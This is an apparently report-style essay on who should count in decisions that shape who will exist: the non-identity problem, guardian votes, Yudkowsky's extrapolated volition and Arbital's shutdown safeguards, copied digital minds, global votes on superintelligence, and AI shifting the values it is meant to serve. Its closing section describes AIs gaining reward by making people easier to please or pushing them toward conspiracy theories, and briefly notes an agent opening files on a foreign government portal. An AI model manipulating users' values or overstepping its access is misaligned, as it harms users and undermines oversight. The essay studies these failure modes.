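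## People who exist only if a certain option wins

The eight villagers exist whether or not the town builds its dam, so an official can compare how they would fare under each option. She can't make this comparison for someone who would exist under only one option. After several generations, this is true of almost everyone, because large decisions change which people meet and when they have children.

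### The non-identity problem

Parfit discussed such decisions in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a country chooses between two economic policies, one of which would give people a slightly higher standard of living over the next century. People would marry different partners depending on the policy, and even couples who would marry either way would conceive their children at different times. A child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm, so she is a different person. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries nobody living in the community would also have been born under the other policy.

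Suppose people today prefer a policy that would use up resources and leave their successors in 300 years much poorer, though still with lives worth living. Those successors would never have existed if we had saved more, so they can't complain that saving would have made them better off. Most people think it would be wrong to use up the resources, yet it is hard to find anyone this would make worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *The morality of creating lives not worth living* describes a radical response by the philosopher David Boonin, who accepts that creating a worse-off person instead of a better-off one harms nobody.

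If Boonin is right, people in the distant future may have no claim under the all-affected principle, however much our decisions shape their lives.

### Whether we affect distant people at all

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö welcomes that conclusion. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, he considers a simple argument against the principle. The principle says that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, but our decisions affect future people, who can't take part, so the principle demands the impossible. One could include only those who can take part, but Tännsjö replies that this might bias the decision in their favour, and that including nobody might then be better. He also doubts that seats in parliament for future generations would give them real representation, since they could never hold their representatives to account.

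He therefore denies that our decisions affect people in the distant future. He divides future people into those who will exist whatever we decide, those who will exist because of what we decide, and those who would have existed if we had decided differently. After a few generations, he thinks, the first group will have almost no members, and a decision would barely affect them. People in the second group would not have been better off if we had decided differently. People in the third group never exist, so we cannot affect them.

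Audiences often objected that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in not being left dangerous nuclear waste. Tännsjö answers that each of them, if her life is worth living, should be glad that we disposed of the waste as we did, because otherwise she wouldn't exist. It is hard to see how they could share an interest that none of them has individually. He still thinks careless disposal would be wrong, but he bases this on a moral theory such as total utilitarianism, on which we should maximize total welfare, rather than on any harm to the people who live with the waste.

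This argument depends on comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. The answer changes if we compare the outcome with what people are entitled to, because people with a right to clean water get less than that even if they owe their existence to the policy that polluted it. Tännsjö knows of such accounts but regards them as a revision of ordinary language. A causal account also gives a different answer. According to *Bontly on harm and the non-identity problem*, Thomas Bontly argues that a risky policy harms future people by causing the catastrophe they suffer. This harm doesn't by itself make the policy wrong, since letting them exist may benefit them more than the catastrophe harms them. But people can have a claim to a say even if a policy isn't wrong and benefits them overall, like the farmer who loses her barn so that her house can be saved.

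The argument is least convincing for people whose lives would be so bad that they would wish they had never existed. Tännsjö grants that they would protest. But he points out that not creating them wouldn't have improved their situation, so he finds it hard to say that we affect them. Many people would rather give up this notion of "affecting" than accept that such people have no complaint.

The argument also doesn't cover the near future. A child born last week will exist whichever policy wins and can't vote on it. Tännsjö relies on our ordinary concern for our children, their children and perhaps one or two more generations, but being cared about is less than having a say. So his original argument against the principle still applies to young children, unless someone can represent them.

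These children may also link people alive now to later generations. People alive now could owe it to today's children to leave them enough to meet their own duties to the next generation. *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap* (2025) defends arguments of this kind, and claims that they limit the need to appeal to values that don't rest on anyone's interests. But these arguments protect distant people only indirectly, through the generations in between, and give them no say of their own.

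### Two votes on who will exist

If we count people who exist only because of a decision, the electorate can again depend on the result. In two cases made up for this report, ten people choose between two plans, Small, which creates nobody, and Large, which creates five more people. Suppose an electorate should consist of everyone who exists, now or later, under the plan it would choose.

In one case, six of the ten want Small, four want Large, and the five new people would be glad to exist. If only the ten vote, Small wins six to four. Nobody else ever exists, so the right people voted and the electorate is self-consistent. If all fifteen could somehow vote, Large would win nine to six. The five would then exist, so this electorate would also be self-consistent.

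In the other case, six of the ten want Large and four want Small, but the five new people would vote for Small. If only the ten vote, Large wins six to four, which creates five people who had no vote. If all fifteen vote, Small wins nine to six, and the five people whose votes decided the result never exist. So neither electorate consists of exactly the people who would exist as a result of its vote.

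Someone who will exist only if a plan is adopted might still vote against it. Her life might be miserable, or she might enjoy it and still think the plan was wrong, as someone can be glad to be alive and condemn the war that brought her grandparents together.

The two cases have the same structure as the cases of the eight villagers who would gain from the new dam and the eight it would harm. We could settle the dam cases by comparing how the villagers would fare under each option. But the five people here would never exist under Small, so they have no level of welfare there to compare, unless never existing counts as one.

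Creating people is also harder to reverse than a decision about a dam. Repeated votes on the dam could go back and forth forever. If the ten choose Large and the five then join the electorate, a majority of nine regrets the plan but can't return to Small, because killing five people is not the same as never having created them. The cycle stops after one round, with the losing side of the first vote now in the majority.

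### Three ways to count people

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people in them, offers three obvious rules. They give different results:

| Who counts | The five are glad to exist | The five would vote for Small |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who will actually exist | Small and Large each have a self-consistent electorate | No electorate is self-consistent |
| Everyone who exists under every option | Small wins 6–4 | Large wins 6–4 |
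| Everyone who could exist | Large wins 9–6 | Small wins 9–6 |

Counting only the people who will actually exist makes the electorate depend on the result, though it sounds like common sense because nobody has to speak for people who never live. Tännsjö gives a similar example on a much larger scale, in which we choose between a future with ten billion very happy people and one with eleven billion other people whose lives are barely worth living. Representatives of the people who will exist will approve whichever future we choose. That would seem to let us do as we please, which he thinks is the wrong answer.

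Counting only those who exist under every option removes the loop, because the result of the vote can't change who they are. It does so by leaving out almost everyone in the distant future. It also causes problems when there are three or more options. Suppose plan A would create Ann and Ben, plan B would create Ben and Cleo, and plan C would create Cleo and Ann. Suppose also that Ben is better off under B than under A, Cleo under C than under B, and Ann under A than under C. If we compare two plans at a time and count whoever exists under both, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. If we count only people who exist under all three plans, nobody has a vote.

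Counting everyone who could exist also removes the loop, as long as the agenda is fixed. But a plan can then win because it would create enough people who favor it. Suppose all ten present people want Small, but Large would create eleven people who are glad to exist. Large would win by eleven votes to ten, and the present people might reasonably feel that the vote was rigged.

### Guardian angels with votes

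Arrhenius states the second and third rules more carefully in a chapter of Bowman's volume. He imagines that each possible future person has a guardian angel who votes for whatever is best for that person. Guardians also represent present people who can't adequately vote for themselves. He uses the guardians to work out an ideal and doesn't propose them as an institution.

How a guardian should vote depends on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. If it can't, a guardian has no reason to prefer an option that creates her charge to one that doesn't. If it can, she should vote to create a person with a good life and against creating one with a bad life. The second view is puzzling, because it seems to require that something can be better or worse for a person in a world where she doesn't exist. According to Bykvist and Campbell's *Persson's Merely Possible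 Persons*, the philosopher Ingmar Persson accepts this and holds that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom non-existence is worse than a good life.

Suppose that existing can be better or worse. Arrhenius then needs six assumptions to get from guardians to total utilitarianism:

1. People who can vote for themselves get votes in proportion to their stakes.
2. Guardians get votes in proportion to the stakes of the people they represent.
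3. A person's stake between two options is the difference in her welfare between them, on a scale that allows comparisons between people.
4. If she exists under only one option, her stake is the size of her welfare under that option.
5. People who vote for themselves vote for whichever option is better for them.
6. The votes decide between each pair of options by majority.

The result follows by adding up the votes. Take two options, A and B, and let v(i, A) be person i's welfare under A. If she exists under both, her votes add v(i, A) − v(i, B) to A's lead, which is a negative number if she prefers B. If she exists only under A, she or her guardian adds v(i, A), which is positive for a good life and negative for a bad one. If she exists only under B, the contribution is −v(i, B). Summed over everyone, this gives

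A's lead = total welfare under A − total welfare under B.

So the option with more total welfare always wins. This result extends Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, which covered only cases where the same people exist under every option.

Weighting the votes by how much each life is worth changes the result in Tännsjö's example. Suppose a very happy life is worth 100 units and a life barely worth living is worth 1. The ten billion happy people would have 1,000 billion votes and the eleven billion others only 11 billion. But if the second population had 1,001 billion people, it would win. Under total utilitarianism, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. With weighted votes, the guardians could outvote people alive today even if those people would lose nearly everything.

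Arrhenius notes that one could treat this result as a refutation of guardians with votes, or as a new, democratic reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. That reason seems weak, because the third assumption makes each unit of welfare count equally and the fourth treats never existing like a life with zero welfare. Anyone who rejects total utilitarianism is likely to reject one of these assumptions already.

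The argument also assumes that the guardians should have votes and that welfare is what counts. Arrhenius questions both assumptions in his chapter. Someone might be seriously upset by what her neighbour reads in private, but this gives her no claim to power over it. A guardian might be entitled only to speak in the debate, make proposals or, in some cases, veto an option. Guardians who could only speak would not outvote the living, however many people they represented.

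Tännsjö sees that representing all possible people according to their stakes would make democracy follow total utilitarianism. He is a total utilitarian and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, but he thinks this stretches the idea of representation too far. When the future is at stake, he would have present voters ask what is morally right and use democracy to find the answer rather than to add up interests. This avoids the puzzle of who should vote on behalf of whom, but the all-affected principle then plays no role in such decisions, and future people depend on the living to judge well.

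If existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing, only people who exist under both of two options have a stake in the choice between them. The option that gives those people the highest total welfare wins, and Arrhenius expects that the living would usually "rule the world". He calls this version necessitarian total utilitarianism. Disturbingly, a guardian is indifferent under it even when one option would create the person she represents for a life of misery.

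### Counting misery but not happiness

If the five new people would be glad to exist, it seems wrong to let their votes decide for Large, since they will exist only if Large wins. But if their lives would be terrible, it seems right to count their objections, even though they will never exist if those objections succeed.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a moral view that treats happiness and misery differently. Roughly, the suffering in a future life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us no such reason to create it but can make creating it permissible. Happiness's role in permitting creation matters because even good lives contain some suffering, which would otherwise count against almost every birth.

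One could adapt this to voting by letting guardians vote against creating people whose lives would be bad overall, but not for creating people whose lives would be good. Small would then win six to four if the five would be glad to exist, and nine to six if they would be miserable. The rule isn't circular in either case, because a guardian doesn't have to know which plan will win.

This seems the best of the voting rules for such choices, but it would not count the five if they enjoyed their lives and objected to Large on principle. It also doesn't settle a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion others with mediocre lives, since nobody in either group would be miserable. And it doesn't resolve the cycle between Ann, Ben and Cleo, who all have good lives.

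### Who belongs in an AI's extrapolation base

The designers of a powerful AI would face the same choice on a much larger scale. If they told it to serve the extrapolated volition of everyone who will ever live, the same circularity would arise, because the AI's actions would partly determine who comes to exist.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts by extrapolating the volition of "humanity's billions as they exist today". He hopes for trillions of future lives or more, and says they might seem far weightier than the six billion people then alive. But he thinks the living carry the "seed complexity", the human values from which later minds would grow, so at least some key decisions are rightly theirs. Their extrapolated volition could also admit others later, and he mentions chimpanzees as possible members in the next round.

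Yudkowsky noticed two problems that resemble decision-dependence. First, the system checks whether anything threatens a future that people would value, but its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still looking for an order of calculation that would prevent an infinite recursion. Second, he thought that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might each lead to a different self-consistent final definition. He would accept any of them, provided that the world turned out to be a good place to live. This is sensible if people care only about getting a good result, but less satisfactory if each starting point would bring different people into existence, who would then endorse it.

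Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on Yudkowsky's proposal, gives several arguments for extrapolating only the volitions of existing humans. It leaves out other mammals partly because including them might be a mistake that nobody could later undo. It also argues that if humans ought to give animals a say, extrapolating human volitions would lead to that result, and that animals' extrapolated preferences might be very strange. It adds that people who want to protect animals can use some of their own influence to do so.

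The dead could likewise join later if the living wished, and until then they can't object. Young children and isolated tribes can't take part in the politics of AI either, but the article includes them. Ignoring them would be unkind, their relatives might take offence, and they will live in the future that the system shapes. "Everyone alive" is also a simple rule that people with different views might accept without arguing over the details.

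Much of this concerns who could cause trouble if the designers left them out, rather than whom the system would affect. The argument that children will be present in the future applies equally to people not yet born. Decision-dependence gives a better reason to include only people who already exist, since the system's actions can't change which people those are, but it doesn't show that leaving out future people is fair.

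Some readers doubt that counting only people alive now is as natural as it looks. One commenter on Arbital imagines people who would give weight to everyone who has ever lived, to people with more influence today, or to future generations, and denies that any of these is an obvious point of agreement. Giving everyone alive an equal share would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, so it might not prevent the conflict it was meant to prevent.

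More optimistically, the choice of base may hardly matter. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that extrapolating one person's values would give the same result as extrapolating everyone's, partly because that person would want the system to consult everyone else. If every possible base would choose the same future, there would be no loop, just as the town's vote and the joint vote agreed when only three villagers opposed the dam. But the designers would have to be confident of this before extrapolating anyone's values.

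### People created without a vote

The hardest case for a base of existing humans involves people whom the system might create. In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that a selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. Such a rule would not hurt the people voting for it, and its victims would not yet exist. He thought it dangerous to rule this out in advance, because designers who write their own moral views into the system are making a decision that belongs to humanity. He suggested at most a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and switch the system off.

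Arbital describes a fuller safeguard for a case in which 90 percent of people would support such a world. The system would first extrapolate the volition of everyone alive. The project contributors' extrapolated volition could then accept or reject the result, but not change its details. If it rejected the result, the system would try again, leaving out any extrapolated volitions that would disregard other people if they had the power. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejected the new result too, the system would shut down.

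This might well save the victims, but only if enough of the contributors care about them. Nobody would have the task of voting on the victims' behalf. Giving each possible victim a guardian would protect them better, and a right against being created for torture would protect them better still, since no majority could override it. Yudkowsky would object that either one requires the designers to decide a moral question for everybody, which is true, but leaving the victims out also requires the designers to do that.

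Adding more members to the base could make the outcome worse, depending on how the system combines their wishes. A 2023 note in the Arbital article credits Thomas Cederborg with an objection to one method. In that method, members bargain over the future from a starting point where each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. If 1 percent of them really wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand the whole future in return for not creating it. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject that starting point.

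*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that first building a limited system that follows instructions would not settle these questions, because a system that serves a whole group could still be built later, and its designers would have to decide who belonged to the group.

### Minds that can be copied

Humans need about two decades to raise a new voter, and the child may disagree with her parents. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that a mind running on a computer could reproduce much faster by copying itself. If each copy had a vote, carrying out a plan that involved making copies could create a majority in favor of it almost at once.

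Suppose that nine of the ten present people oppose a plan and one supports it. The plan would make nine copies of its supporter, who would all be glad to exist and share her views. If only the present people count, the plan loses. If the copies count too, it wins by ten to nine. Each electorate is self-consistent, so the rule that counts everyone who will actually exist doesn't determine which one to use. Extrapolation may not help either, because a copy might still favour the plan after learning everything about it.

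In another chapter of Bowman's volume, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes artificial minds as such from the demos, but that a member must meet standards both as an agent and as a being whose interests matter. They are uncertain whether artificial minds will ever meet these standards. If a copy did, it would be hard to justify denying it a vote merely because of how it came into existence.

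Copies could instead share the original's single vote. The plan would then lose nine to one whether or not the copies took part, so nobody would gain votes by copying herself. This looks fair at first, when the copies have the same memories and want the same things. Twenty years later they might have different friends, work and political views, and each would still have only a tenth of a vote. A designer could also get around the rule by building new minds that supported the plan but were not copies of anyone.

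Giving votes in proportion to stakes would not solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for digital minds that could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Under Arrhenius's assumptions, a mind that stood to gain a thousand times as much from existing as a human would have a thousand times as many votes for its own creation. A plan to create such minds would therefore need relatively few of them to outvote everyone alive.

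Limiting the electorate to people who exist before the vote would stop a plan from winning with the votes of minds it had yet to create. But anyone who knew the cut-off date could make copies the day before, so the date would have to fall before anyone had the chance. Minds created later could still have guardians to vote against plans that would make them miserable. If they would be happy, people alive before the cut-off would decide whether they ever existed.

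## Whether a superintelligence that affects everyone removes the problem

A powerful enough AI might seem to remove the boundary problem for people who are already alive. The loop arises because different options affect different people. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field, could change or end every human life. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020) gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would still share the risk. If every option affects everyone, an official can put everyone on the electoral roll without predicting the result of the vote.

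If every option affects everyone alive, then the fourth premise of the incoherence objection, that the options affect different people, is false. In the notation used for the dam, let N be everyone alive, so that A(o) = N for every option o. Then A(f(S)) = N whichever electorate S makes the choice, so the equation S = A(f(S)) has exactly one solution, S = N.

### Two meanings of "affects"

Suppose an option affects someone if it would change her life compared with the status quo. The argument then works only if every option affects everyone. If one option leaves even one person's life unchanged, the list of affected people again depends on which option is chosen.

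Arrhenius's difference test requires much less, because a single far-reaching option can give everyone a stake. If a government can spend its money on either a superintelligence or local roads, the girl in Azerbaijan has a stake in the choice, even though the roads would do nothing for her.

However, under this test, people whom every option would harm equally get no vote, like group Y when both policies left it at −10. If a company has already decided to build a superintelligence and is choosing between two designs that would both kill everyone, nobody has a stake in the choice, so nobody gets a vote. Even when a superintelligence would affect everyone, people get a vote only if the agenda includes an option under which they would fare differently.

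### Adding the option not to build

Not building a superintelligence is already a serious proposal. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban it in September 2026.

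If we measure effects against the status quo, the argument fails, because a ban would leave the girl's life as it is. Suppose one country could build a superintelligence, and a ban would affect only that country, by closing its AI companies. If the country wants to build but the rest of the world would outvote it, no electorate is self-consistent, just as none was when the new dam would harm eight villagers. If the country prefers a ban but the rest of the world would vote to build, there are two self-consistent electorates, the country alone and the whole world.

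The second case is plausible. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. On balance, people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, while people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most hopeful. The survey was about AI in general, so it doesn't show how anyone would vote on superintelligence. But if opinion on superintelligence followed the same pattern, Americans voting alone might choose to ban it, while a worldwide electorate might choose to build it.

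A defender could reply that a ban would affect everyone too, because it would deny them the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues think a superintelligence might soon lead to technology that frees people from ageing, so some people alive today might survive only if it arrives soon enough. Missing that cure would be an enormous loss, but the people denied it would be worse off than they would have been with the superintelligence, not worse off than they are now. Anyone who counts this loss is using the difference test, which compares the options with each other.

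So the difference test gives the better version of the argument, which seems to succeed for the choice between building and not building a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a common expert estimate of around a 10 percent chance that future AI causes human extinction. Even a much smaller chance would give everyone alive a stake, whichever option won. Everyone gets a vote here because of two options that people are actually debating, whereas Goodin reached a universal electorate by counting options that nobody had proposed. The argument therefore doesn't imply that the world should also vote on the curriculum in Waco.

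The result doesn't extend to every decision about the system. Suppose a government is considering only a limited AI that would design medicines for its own hospitals and have no connection to the outside world. If the limits would certainly hold, the girl has no stake in whether the government builds it. If they might fail, she does have a stake, and someone must estimate how likely failure is. A company that wanted to keep outsiders off the roll could also split one decision into many, such as where to put a data centre and how long to train a model, and describe each as local.

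### When a rival would build it anyway

Opponents of a ban often argue that other countries would carry on regardless. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, illustrated this with the Chinese company Alibaba. Shortly after the 2025 statement, Alibaba's head announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

The problem remains even if a superintelligence affects everyone. Suppose two countries could each build one, and people elsewhere would be equally badly off whether one or both did. Letting these outsiders vote in both countries would be self-consistent if there were enough of them to stop both projects. Letting them vote in neither would also be self-consistent, since each country could say that the other would build it anyway. Countries that reason this way resemble the two towns that polluted the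 same river.

In practice the outsiders would probably keep some stake in each country's decision, because a second superintelligence could be safer than the first or arrive years later. But that stake could be far smaller than their stake in whether anyone builds one at all.

Treating the two decisions as one would solve the problem. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a reason to do so in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that the AI race "is not a law of nature" and blamed the companies' own choices (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that under certain conditions a moratorium is in a state's own interest. A joint decision is also easier to define here than for pollution, because few countries are close to building such a system. But no existing body can make that decision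 for all of them.

### Equal exposure and unequal stakes

Even if everyone should vote, their votes might not carry equal weight. In an imaginary world of 100 people, ten own shares in the company that would build the superintelligence. Everyone's life is now worth 50 units. Building it carries a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, which would leave them all at 0. If it goes well, either the shareholders keep most of the gains or everyone shares them equally.

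| If the system is built | Shareholder, if it goes well | Anyone else, if it goes well | Expected change per shareholder | Expected change for each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders keep most of the gains | 100 | 52 | +40 | −3.2 |
| Everyone shares the gains equally | 56.8 | 56.8 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Suppose people vote for whatever gives them the highest expected welfare. If the shareholders would keep most of the gains and each person has one vote, building loses 90 to 10. If votes are instead proportional to expected stakes, building wins 400 to 288. Everyone is in the electorate both times, so including everyone doesn't determine the result. If everyone would share the gains, they would vote unanimously to build.

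People of different ages can also have opposing stakes. In a chapter of Bowman's volume, the philosopher Axel Gosseries considers whether elderly voters should have less weight because they will live with the results for less time. He finds the argument somewhat persuasive but worries about what it would do to their self-respect. With a superintelligence, the premise that they have less time could be false. If the system could stop ageing, a woman of 85 might gain centuries from an early success and lose only a few years in a disaster. A man of 20 faces the same risk but has time to wait for a safer system. Both have a great deal at stake in a 30-year delay, and they would probably vote against each other.

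### Who belongs to "everyone"

So far "everyone" has meant all living humans. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that spacecraft could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, whose resources could support about 10^35 human lives or at least 10^58 digital minds. Almost all of these lives would exist only if someone developed the necessary technology and humanity survived the attempt. So the reach that gives every living person a stake in the decision also makes the number of future people depend heavily on it. If "everyone" includes those future people, the circularity returns, as it did for the people whom the plan called Large would create.

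Animals already exist, so limiting the electorate to existing beings doesn't exclude them, and they could have a lot at stake. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mainly about people who want to eat meat and only slightly about animal welfare. In a poor society she would allow factory farming because it makes meat cheaper, but in a sufficiently rich one she would discourage it. A superintelligence that made the world very rich might therefore end factory farming, provided those in charge cared about animals at all. A defender of the all-affected principle who wants to leave animals out needs a reason other than that animals are unaffected, such as their inability to take part in politics.

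Some digital minds might already exist by the time of the vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that training an AI system often produces many agents, and that it is unclear how sophisticated these can become before some can suffer. An official who could predict every consequence of each option would still not know whether to count these agents.

### A share of the benefits

Bostrom and colleagues conclude from the girl's exposure that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well, but they don't claim that it entitles her to a vote. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which asks policymakers to consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. Compensation for the risk itself matters most when nobody could compensate the victims for the harm, for instance because they would be dead. They add that applying the principle shouldn't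 discourage useful experiments.

Like Owen's duty to justify decisions, this claim is tied to a particular option. If someone builds a superintelligence, they owe a share to everyone exposed to it; otherwise, no one is owed anything. Who is owed a share still depends on when it is built, since the claim covers people alive at the transition and anyone else it could harm, and a delay of several decades would change who those people are. But this isn't circular, because the builders can work out whom they owe without knowing who should have voted.

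A small share of the gains could leave the girl worse off on average than if nobody had built the system. In the invented world, a person at 50 units who faces a 10 percent chance of losing everything breaks even only if success would raise her to about 55.6. If the shareholders keep most of the gains, most people would reach only 52.

Bostrom and colleagues think generosity could become cheap. If the world economy grew to 50 or 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it could give every human an income of $40,000 a year. That might amply compensate many people. But it would not compensate someone who likes her present life and doesn't want to gamble it at any price, and a right to compensation would not let her refuse the gamble.

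She would also have to trust the winners to compensate her as promised. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it, so both could agree in advance to share. But once one country had a superintelligence, that country would have no incentive to share. This suggests the girl needs some power over the decision before anyone builds the system, if only to make the promise binding.

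### A say for the whole world

Bostrom and colleagues are more doubtful about political participation than about sharing benefits. Participation can improve decisions by bringing in more information, and it can ensure that different people's interests count. A superintelligence might do both better than voters, because it could know more than they do and infer their preferences from their behaviour. Participation might still be valuable in itself, though Bostrom and colleagues suggest people could come to find it quaint if it only made things worse.

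These doubts concern a world that already has a superintelligence, so they don't count against a vote on whether to build one. The same paper makes two other demands that do count against such a vote. It says that those in charge should understand the technology and be able to act quickly, but a worldwide vote would be slow and would include billions of people who know little about AI. However, the paper also accepts that governments could slow development until slower ways of deciding can keep up.

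*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a more favourable test, on which the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision burdens or benefits third parties, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. Building a superintelligence plainly meets all three conditions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) envisages a process in which "all impacted rights-holders" hold decision-makers to account. That process could be a vote, but courts or public hearings might also qualify.

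*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the argument that people would be better off if those an AI will affect decided how it should behave. It considers whether this is meant as a generalisation or as a claim about particular cases, and warns democrats to take rule by experts seriously. The distinction matters for a superintelligence because democracies could usually serve their citizens better than experts would and still do worse on the one irreversible decision the world may have to make. A defender would do better to rely on fairness, since the girl's claim not to have others gamble with her life doesn't depend on her being a good judge of AI.

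Those who want everyone in the world to have a say must also decide how to allocate votes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which discusses letting people vote on principles for AI, asks whether individuals or states should be represented. In the UN General Assembly, India has one vote, and so does Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. Either system could represent everyone, but the two could give opposite results.

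The 2025 statement's demand for public support raises the same difficulty because it doesn't specify which public. In a poll of six rich countries, support for pausing AI development ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Between 30 and 40 percent in each country wanted it to continue. These results don't show whether people in poorer countries, such as Nigeria or India, would agree.

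### Who decided in 2026

Nobody has given the whole world such a say. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council, a body of 15 states. Sam Altman of OpenAI told it that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports. He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them, which would not help people whose governments aren't accountable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common testing standards and a system for notifying countries of AI incidents, according to Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating*. Notifying countries is useful, but it doesn't give them a say. The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

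Six days after the briefing, Trump and the executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement on safety policies, audits and risk reviews. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for independent committees of their boards to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies would therefore choose their own auditors. Their systems also affect people far outside the United States. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal, but Australia is not a party to the accord. Americans, unlike Australians, had some influence over the government that signed it.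 Shortly before the November elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence, and those voters could express their opposition at the polls.

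## When an AI changes the values it is meant to serve

A company could build superintelligence even if most voters oppose it today, and living with it could change their minds. The company might then claim that the system gives people what they want. People who had welcomed the system might also come to hate it. So even if everyone agrees on whose values an AI should serve, those values may depend on what the AI does.

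### The circle between policy and values

Suppose designers instruct an AI to do whatever people's values favour. Call the AI's rule for choosing its actions its policy. Let V(P) be the values people would hold after living under policy P, and let best(V) be the policy that a set of values V favours most. The AI then needs a policy that satisfies

P = best(V(P)).

In words, people who have lived under the policy must favour it over the alternatives. The equation has the same form as S = A(f(S)), the condition for a self-consistent electorate. In a vote, though, the decision changed who counted, while here the same people count throughout and their values change. (The voters who approved of a decision afterwards had fixed preferences.)

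The two cases below are original to this report. An AI serves 100 people and can either do their work for them or coach them to do it themselves.

In the first case, people adapt. After ten years without work, all 100 value leisure and want the AI to go on working for them, while after ten years of coaching, all 100 value skill and want to go on learning. People will endorse whichever policy the AI happens to start with. Both policies therefore satisfy the equation, and the instruction gives the AI no reason to prefer one.

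In the second case, people tire of what they have. After ten years of leisure they want to be good at something, and after ten years of coaching they are exhausted and want the AI to take over. Neither policy satisfies the equation. If the AI changed its policy whenever people's values changed, it would switch back and forth every ten years.

A compromise can solve the second case. Suppose the AI could do any share x of the work, and people who had lived with a share x came to want a share of 1 − x. Then a share of one half is self-consistent, because people who have lived with it want it. As with the lottery over the dam, a solution exists because small changes in the share make only small changes in what people want. However, a self-consistent share need not be a good policy, because the AI may have won people's approval by changing them in ways they would once have dreaded.

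### Which moment's values count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that learns from rewards. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total score.

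Carroll and colleagues add a person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. If no single policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, the model is "normatively ambiguous", and designers have to choose which reward function the AI should use.

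Two of their examples match the two cases above. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now never wants to see them, but if they made him a believer he would always want to see them, so each policy produces values that favour it. The other example adapts a case of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it unless his AI assistant motivates him. He would favour being motivated if the AI left him alone, but if he became a poet he would dislike the life and oppose having been motivated.

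Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give the AI, and find a fault in each.

| Values used to score the AI's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Her values at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI gains by winning her over |
| Her values at the start | The AI locks them in, and may leave her miserable by her later values |
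| The values she would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and it still pushes Derek |
| Her values at each moment, as long as they develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI may only do nothing |
| Her present values, looking one step ahead | The AI can still influence her, and it becomes less capable |
| One set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
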